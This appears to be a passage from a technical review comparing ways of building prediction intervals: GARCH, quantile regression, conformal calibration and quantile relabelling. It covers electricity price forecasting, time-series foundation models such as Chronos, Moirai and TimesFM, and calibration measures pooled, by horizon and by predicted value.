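Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, forecast German hourly electricity prices one day ahead. Their data start in October 2018, and they kept the year to November 2024 for testing. The point forecaster is a linear autoregression that also uses forecasts of demand and renewable output, with a penalty that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero. They fitted it to the latest 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,461 days and averaged the four forecasts. They then built intervals in three ways:

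- GARCH models, one for each hour of the day, forecast the variance of the errors, and a normal distribution gives the quantiles.
- Quantile regression averaging uses the four forecasts as inputs and estimates each percentile directly.
- Conformal calibration adds the same margin on both sides, taken from recent absolute errors at the same hour.

The table gives coverage at four nominal levels and widths in euros per megawatt-hour. The last column is the continuous ranked probability score (lower is better).

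| Method | 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% | Width at 90% | Width at 98% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 55.2% | 84.1% | 91.7% | 97.6% | 57.1 | 80.8 | 4.662 |
| Quantile regression averaging | 45.1% | 77.9% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 54.1 | 98.7 | 4.670 |
| Conformal calibration | 52.3% | 82.1% | 91.4% | 98.2% | 52.8 | 83.6 | 4.666 |

The scores differ by less than 0.2%. The differences in coverage at 90% are also small for one year of data. The test year has almost 8,800 hourly prices, but errors in neighbouring hours are similar. If all 24 prices in a day fell inside their intervals or all fell outside, the year would contain only 366 independent forecasts, and the standard error of the coverage would be 1.6 percentage points. The coverage of all three methods is within about one standard error of 90%.

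The GARCH intervals cover too much at 50% and slightly too little at 98%, as a normal distribution does when the errors have heavy tails. For example, if the errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the forecaster fits a normal distribution with the same variance, the 50% interval covers 67% of outcomes and the 80% interval covers 89%, because rare extreme errors inflate the variance. The 98% interval covers only 97%, because the normal distribution still underestimates how far the extremes reach. For any normal distribution, the 98% interval is 3.4 times as wide as the 50% interval. The conformal intervals aren't limited to this ratio, and theirs is 4.1.

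Quantile regression averaging did worse than conformal calibration at the extremes of the distribution. Its 90% and 98% intervals were both wider and covered less. The fit probably had little data in the tails. If Lebedev and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each hour to the single validation year, only three or four prices would lie beyond each end of the 98% interval, and the under-coverage expected from the theorem for quantile regression would by itself lower the 90% interval's coverage by about one percentage point.

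Changing the point forecaster mattered far more than changing the interval method. Lebedev and colleagues also trained a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each hour. Its average absolute error was 17.2 euros, compared with 12.7 for the linear model. Its 90% intervals covered only 81.5% of prices, although they were wider than the conformal intervals around the linear forecasts. Conformal calibration raised the network's coverage to 87.9% and widened its intervals from 58.8 to 66.7. It also cut the standard deviation of coverage across ten training runs from 3.6 points to 0.4. But the score only improved from 6.39 to 6.33, still far behind the linear model. Coverage may have stayed below 90% because the calibration errors at first came from the same year used to tune the network, which tends to make errors look too small.

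A better distribution improved the network's intervals nearly as much as calibration did. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and pools the results. Its 90% intervals covered 87.4% of outcomes at a width of 61.4. Calibrating them raised coverage to 88.2% but made the score slightly worse (5.94 against 5.90), probably because a constant margin for each hour replaced widths that had varied from day to day. Good point forecasts don't ensure good intervals. An evidential network, which also estimates how uncertain its own mean and variance are, had the lowest average absolute error of all the networks, but its nominal 90% intervals covered only 13.4% of outcomes before calibration and 87.7% after.

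### One network, four kinds of output

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the output layer in five time-series foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong). They froze everything but the last layer of each model and trained four replacements for it on the same large collection of blended series. One replacement outputs quantiles, and the others output the parameters of a normal distribution, a Student's t distribution, or a mixture of four distributions. The retrained quantile layers forecast as well as the original ones, which suggests that the retraining worked.

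They measured calibration on six datasets, from hourly product reviews to monthly patent counts. The probabilistic calibration error is the average absolute difference, over the nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%, between the nominal level and the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast quantile. If 14% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, the difference at that level is four points. A second measure averages the shortfall in coverage of the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals and keeps its sign, so it shows whether intervals are too narrow or too wide.

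The quantile, Student's t and mixture layers had very similar calibration on every dataset. The normal layers were clearly worse, and their intervals were consistently too wide. Adler and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution is not flexible enough. The test only included intervals at 80% or below, and the example with heavy-tailed errors suggests that an inflated variance makes such intervals too wide. The normal layers' 99% intervals might have been too narrow.

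So a distributional output matched a direct one as long as its shape could adapt to the data. Adler and colleagues also compared the original foundation models with ARIMA and N-BEATS (a neural network trained on each dataset), and both had intervals that were too wide. This is weaker evidence about direct and distributional outputs, because the models differ in much more than their outputs. ARIMA was less well calibrated than the foundation models on a simulated first-order autoregression, which it should fit almost perfectly, so the way Adler and colleagues set it up may partly explain its poor calibration.

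They also give an example of how the pinball loss, like the interval score, mixes calibration with accuracy. On blood glucose data, ARIMA had the lowest pinball loss, although other models were better calibrated.

### Four classes of method on ordinary regression data

Dewolf and colleagues compared Bayesian, ensemble, direct and conformal methods on ten regression datasets with between 135 and 52,397 cases. The Bayesian methods were two versions of the Gaussian process, a model that treats all outcomes as jointly normal. The ensembles pooled several neural networks or several passes through one. The direct method was a quantile regression network, and the conformal methods put a constant margin around a network's or a random forest's point forecasts. The researchers used 50 random splits of the data and a nominal coverage of 90% in each test. They ran the Bayesian, ensemble and direct methods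 with and without conformal calibration, which used half of the training cases.

Without calibration, coverage varied widely between datasets. The methods based on a probability model came closest to 90%, ahead of quantile regression. After calibration, every method was close to 90%, and no method had the narrowest intervals on all the datasets. Methods that were already well calibrated did better without the calibration step, because they could train on twice as many cases. Training on 75% of the cases instead of 50% made the calibrated intervals 7% narrower on average and hardly changed coverage.

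The quantile regression network may have been at a disadvantage. Dewolf and colleagues trained it to estimate the 10% and 90% quantiles, which are easier to estimate than the 5% and 95% quantiles, and relied on calibration to widen the resulting 80% interval to 90%. If they used the same quantiles for the uncalibrated version, it would have covered only 80% of outcomes even with perfect estimates.

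The datasets also show that assuming a normal distribution can make intervals far too wide when a few outcomes are extreme. Two of them count comments on Facebook posts and blogs, where most posts get few and some get a great many. On these, the two ensembles that fit a normal distribution with its own variance gave intervals about a hundred times as wide as those from the other methods. Dewolf and colleagues found that the width fell sharply once they removed the largest counts. Quantile and conformal methods gave reasonable intervals on the same data, because a small share of extreme outcomes doesn't move the 5% and 95% quantiles much.

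### Errors that cancel across horizons and forecasts

Foundation models usually forecast many steps at once, and a calibration error pooled over all the steps can hide errors that cancel. The study *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) therefore uses three measures. Write τ for a quantile level, q for the forecast quantile and p_h(τ) for the share of outcomes below it at horizon h. For each level, the errors are

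pooled: | average of p_h(τ) over all horizons − τ |

by horizon: average over horizons of | p_h(τ) − τ |

by predicted value: average over horizons and forecasts of | P(Y ≤ q | q) − τ |

and each is then averaged over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. The last measure asks whether the level is right among forecasts with similar values of q. For example, when a model says that demand has a 90% chance of being below 30 gigawatts, demand should be below 30 gigawatts in 90% of those cases.

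Suppose a forecaster issues a 90% quantile for tomorrow and another for next week, and half of the quantiles at each horizon are high and half are low. The table shows the share of outcomes below the quantile.

| | Tomorrow | Next week |
|---|---|---|
| High forecast quantiles | 100% | 94% |
| Low forecast quantiles | 92% | 74% |
| All forecasts | 96% | 84% |

Over all forecasts, 90% of outcomes are below the quantile, so the pooled error is zero. The error by horizon is six points. The error by predicted value is the average of 10, 2, 4 and 16, which is eight points. The errors always come in this order, because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values.

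The stricter errors are harder to estimate. With 50 forecasts at a horizon, even a perfect forecast of the median would have an average error of about 5.6 points by chance. To estimate the error by predicted value, the study fits the share of outcomes below the quantile as a curve that can only rise with the predicted value. This needs no tuning, but it can miss patterns in which the share falls. The study also shuffles the records of hits and misses between series to measure how much of this error comes from chance. On average, the error by predicted value was 3.5 points larger than the error by horizon, and chance accounts for roughly half of that difference.

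### Fourteen foundation models on 55 datasets

The study ran 14 foundation models, without further training, on 55 datasets covering energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing. Some models output the parameters of a distribution, some output probabilities for ranges of values, some output quantiles, and one, Sundial, generates sample paths. The table gives the three errors in percentage points. Its last column shows how much the pooled error fell after a correction described below.

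| Output | Models | Pooled | By horizon | By predicted value | Fall in pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution parameters | Moirai (five versions) | 4.8–5.4 | 7.8–8.6 | 12.0–12.8 | 9–20% |
| Quantiles | Chronos-Bolt (two sizes), TiRex | 5.0–5.2 | 8.0–8.3 | 11.6–12.3 | 12–24% |
| Quantiles | Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 40% |
| Quantiles | TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 51% |
| Probabilities of ranges | TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 21% |
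| Probabilities of ranges | Chronos-T5 (two sizes) | 10.2–10.4 | 12.4–12.5 | 14.9–15.2 | 60–62% |
| Sample paths | Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 58% |

The models that output distribution parameters or quantiles did best overall, with no clear difference between the two groups. The average pooled error is 5.2 points for the five distributional models and 5.8 for the five quantile models. The average error by predicted value is 12.3 points for the distributional models and 12.1 for the quantile models. These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets.

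All five distributional models are versions of one company's model, Moirai, so the study can't separate the effect of their output from that of the rest of Moirai's design. Similarly, Chronos-T5, which outputs probabilities for ranges of values and generates its forecast one step at a time, has about twice the pooled error of Chronos-Bolt, which outputs quantiles. But Chronos-Bolt also changed how the model produces its forecasts. The tests that swapped output layers are better evidence, and in them the quantile, Student's t and mixture outputs were equally good.

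Sundial's intervals were much too narrow, and its nominal 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Raising the number of sample paths from 100 to 500 changed the errors by at most 0.2 points, so the number of paths was not the reason.

The average error by horizon was 40% higher than the pooled error, and it was higher for 98% of model-dataset combinations. The gap widens with forecast length. On 21 datasets with several forecast lengths, the pooled error rose from 5.6 points at about 49 steps to 9.7 at about 737 steps, while the error at the worst horizon rose from 13 to 30.

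In one case, the smallest Moirai model forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, and the share of outcomes below a quantile was off by only 0.8 percentage points when pooled over the 48 hours. At some horizons it was off by up to 38 points, depending on the hour of the day, but these errors cancelled in the pooled figure. They would not cancel for someone who used the intervals only to plan for the morning rush.

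Errors in high and low forecasts also cancelled out. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When the small version of Chronos-T5 predicted slow traffic, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both sets of forecasts were too extreme, as the pollution peaks were lower and the traffic jams milder than predicted. The study found this pattern across several models and datasets.

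These results fit with those of Adler and colleagues, who concluded that foundation models are well calibrated. The models' calibration errors were mostly around or below five points, close to the pooled errors of the better models here. The stricter measures give less favourable results.

### Relabelling the quantiles

The simplest correction for a pretrained model keeps its forecasts but relabels their quantiles. If 90% of held-out outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, that quantile becomes the new 90% quantile. In general, the new τ-quantile is the old quantile at level g(τ), where g is an increasing function estimated from held-out forecasts.

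For example, Chronos-2's nominal 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle covered 77% of later outcomes. In the earliest forecasts, about 5% of outcomes fell below its 2.1% quantile and about 95% fell below its 97.5% quantile. Using these two quantiles as the ends of the interval raised coverage to 91%.

Relabelling changes each interval in proportion to the model's estimate of the spread, so it can avoid the uneven coverage that conformalized quantile regression causes by adding a constant. In the earlier example with fitted intervals of ±1.3 and ±3.9, it would restore 90% coverage in both calm and noisy periods by using the forecaster's 1.9% and 98.1% quantiles. This requires the forecaster to have those quantiles, so a model whose highest level is 90% can't widen its widest interval this way.

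The study fitted the map g to the earliest 20% of forecasts for each of 42 datasets and tested it on the rest. The pooled error fell by 37% on average, the error by horizon by 19% and the error by predicted value by 15%. Models with the largest pooled errors improved most, but the error by horizon fell for only 62% of model-dataset combinations.

A single map can't do much more than this because it moves every forecast at a given level in the same direction. In the example above, 96% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile for tomorrow and 84% fall below the one for next week. Raising the quantile brings next week's share closer to 90% but can't lower tomorrow's, and lowering it does the reverse. The study proves that the error by horizon can't fall below half the difference between the original error by horizon and the original pooled error. Here the difference is six points, so the minimum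 is three, which the forecaster would reach if next week's share rose to 90% while tomorrow's stayed at 96%.

The same argument applies to high and low forecasts. In the following week, too few outcomes fall below the low quantiles and too many fall below the high ones, so any single change improves one group and leaves the other the same or worse. In the air pollution and traffic cases, relabelling barely changed the extra error by predicted value. On the hourly traffic speeds, where the errors cancelled between hours of the day, relabelling increased the error by horizon from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

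Removing the pooled error can raise the error measured by predicted value. The study constructs a case in which a model predicts the same median in two situations, but outcomes are nearly always below it in one and above it in the other. Grouping the forecasts by predicted median puts both situations in the same group, so the measured error is close to zero. After relabelling, the model reports a different quantile in each situation, and the measured error rises to 50 points. Most of that fault existed before relabelling but didn't show up in the measure.

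The pooled error fell by 67% when the researchers drew the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, compared with 37% when they took the earliest ones. This is probably because the series changed after the early forecasts, and a random sample includes some of the later behaviour. A forecaster can't take such a sample in practice.

Four ways of estimating the map gave similar results because they all estimate the same curve from the same held-out forecasts. They differ mainly beyond the levels used for fitting. When the maps were fitted to the levels from 10% to 90% and applied to the 1%, 5%, 95% and 99% quantiles, a two-parameter logistic curve more than halved the average error. Isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve, treats all levels beyond the last fitted one as the same, so its error at the 1% and 99% levels was larger than with no correction.

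A separate map for each horizon or each range of forecasts could remove the errors that a single map leaves, but each map would need its own held-out data. Conformal calibration by group has the same trade-off.

### What competitors and developers chose

The M4 competition of 2018 gave early support to direct estimation. Its winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network and trained the network on a loss based on the interval score. His 95% intervals covered close to 95% of outcomes across 100,000 series, while most entrants' intervals covered too few. But the runner-up also came close to 95% by taking weighted averages of the intervals from simple classical methods, so the competition did not show that good coverage requires direct estimation.

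*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model from The Forecasting Company. It reports that most foundation models now output quantiles at fixed levels, because this is simpler and takes less computation than drawing samples from a distribution. Toto, one of the models it uses for comparison, switched to quantiles in its second version. On a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, where lower scores are better and a simple seasonal forecast scores 1, Toto's first version scored 0.517. The second version scored 0.496 with about a seventh of the parameters, and 0.476 in its largest size.

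This isn't a controlled comparison, since the two versions differ in other ways. The benchmark also favours quantile models, because it averages pinball losses at nine levels, which is nearly what these models minimize in training. Its results for Sundial are consistent with the calibration study. Sundial's point forecasts were as accurate as those of the first Toto (0.750 for both), but its score for the whole distribution was worse (0.559 against 0.517), as would happen if its intervals were too narrow.

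### When each route suits

When data are scarce, assumptions help more than flexibility. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, construct intervals for forecasts of annual economic growth in Germany and the United States from past forecast errors. The German data contain 1,307 errors, but they cover only 32 target years, and errors for the same year tend to be similar. The forecasts were also made at 525 distances from the end of the target year, so there are about 2.5 errors per distance.

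Krüger and Plett therefore assume that uncertainty changes smoothly with the number of weeks h to the end of the year. In their simplest model the errors are normal with standard deviation

σ_h = θ₁ / (1 + exp(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃))

which is small when the year is almost over, rises steeply and then levels off. This model and a second one that assumes only symmetric errors performed well despite their simplicity. Coverage was close to nominal, and for the United States the intervals clearly beat those from a survey of professional economists. The results for Germany imply that an 80% interval in mid-September is about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year and ±2 for the next. Sharing information across horizons does most of the work here, and a forecaster could do it with either route.

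If the user needs only one level and there are plenty of past cases, direct estimation is the natural choice, because it avoids assumptions about parts of the distribution the user doesn't need. Conformal calibration then corrects the average coverage. However, a network trained for a 90% interval has to be retrained for a 95% one, as Dewolf and colleagues point out. A fitted distribution avoids this by giving every level at once. A network with many quantile outputs also avoids retraining, as does a quantile regression forest, which estimates the whole distribution from the outcomes of similar training cases. The forest has to store those outcomes and recompute the distribution for each forecast, which is slow on large datasets.

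Neither directly estimated nor distributional intervals are reliable far out in the tails. Meyer and colleagues trained their model on five levels between 10% and 90%, and they note that it was not trained to place quantiles outside that range. Chronos-2 can output quantiles from 1% to 99%. In the calibration study, its average error by horizon at the 1% level was one percentage point, the same as for a Moirai model that outputs a distribution. That error is as large as the nominal probability itself. At the 10% level, the errors were five to six points, or about half the nominal probability. A distribution can always be extended to the 0.1% quantile, but the result then depends almost entirely on the assumed shape. With a long record of errors, conformal calibration at the level in question is safer.

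When the noise level changes, the gas price comparison found no consistent winner between the two routes.

For totals, such as a week's demand, sample paths from a fitted distribution have the advantage if the model captures the dependence between days correctly. Suppose the errors are normal and each day's 90% interval is ±10. The interval for the seven-day total is ±26 if the daily errors are independent and ±70 if they always move together.

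Paths also affect coverage at each step when a model feeds its own forecasts back in to reach distant horizons. Adler and colleagues compared continuing the forecast separately from each predicted quantile with continuing it from many random draws. The random draws gave better calibrated intervals but took more computing time. Both methods' intervals were too narrow, especially when the model forecast only a few steps at a time. With quantile continuations of 16 or 32 steps, coverage was often more than 15 percentage points below the stated level. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast the whole horizon in one pass, were usually better calibrated and needed much less computation, but their quantiles don't provide paths. A forecaster who needs totals can draw paths, compute the total for each, and calibrate the resulting intervals against the errors of past totals.
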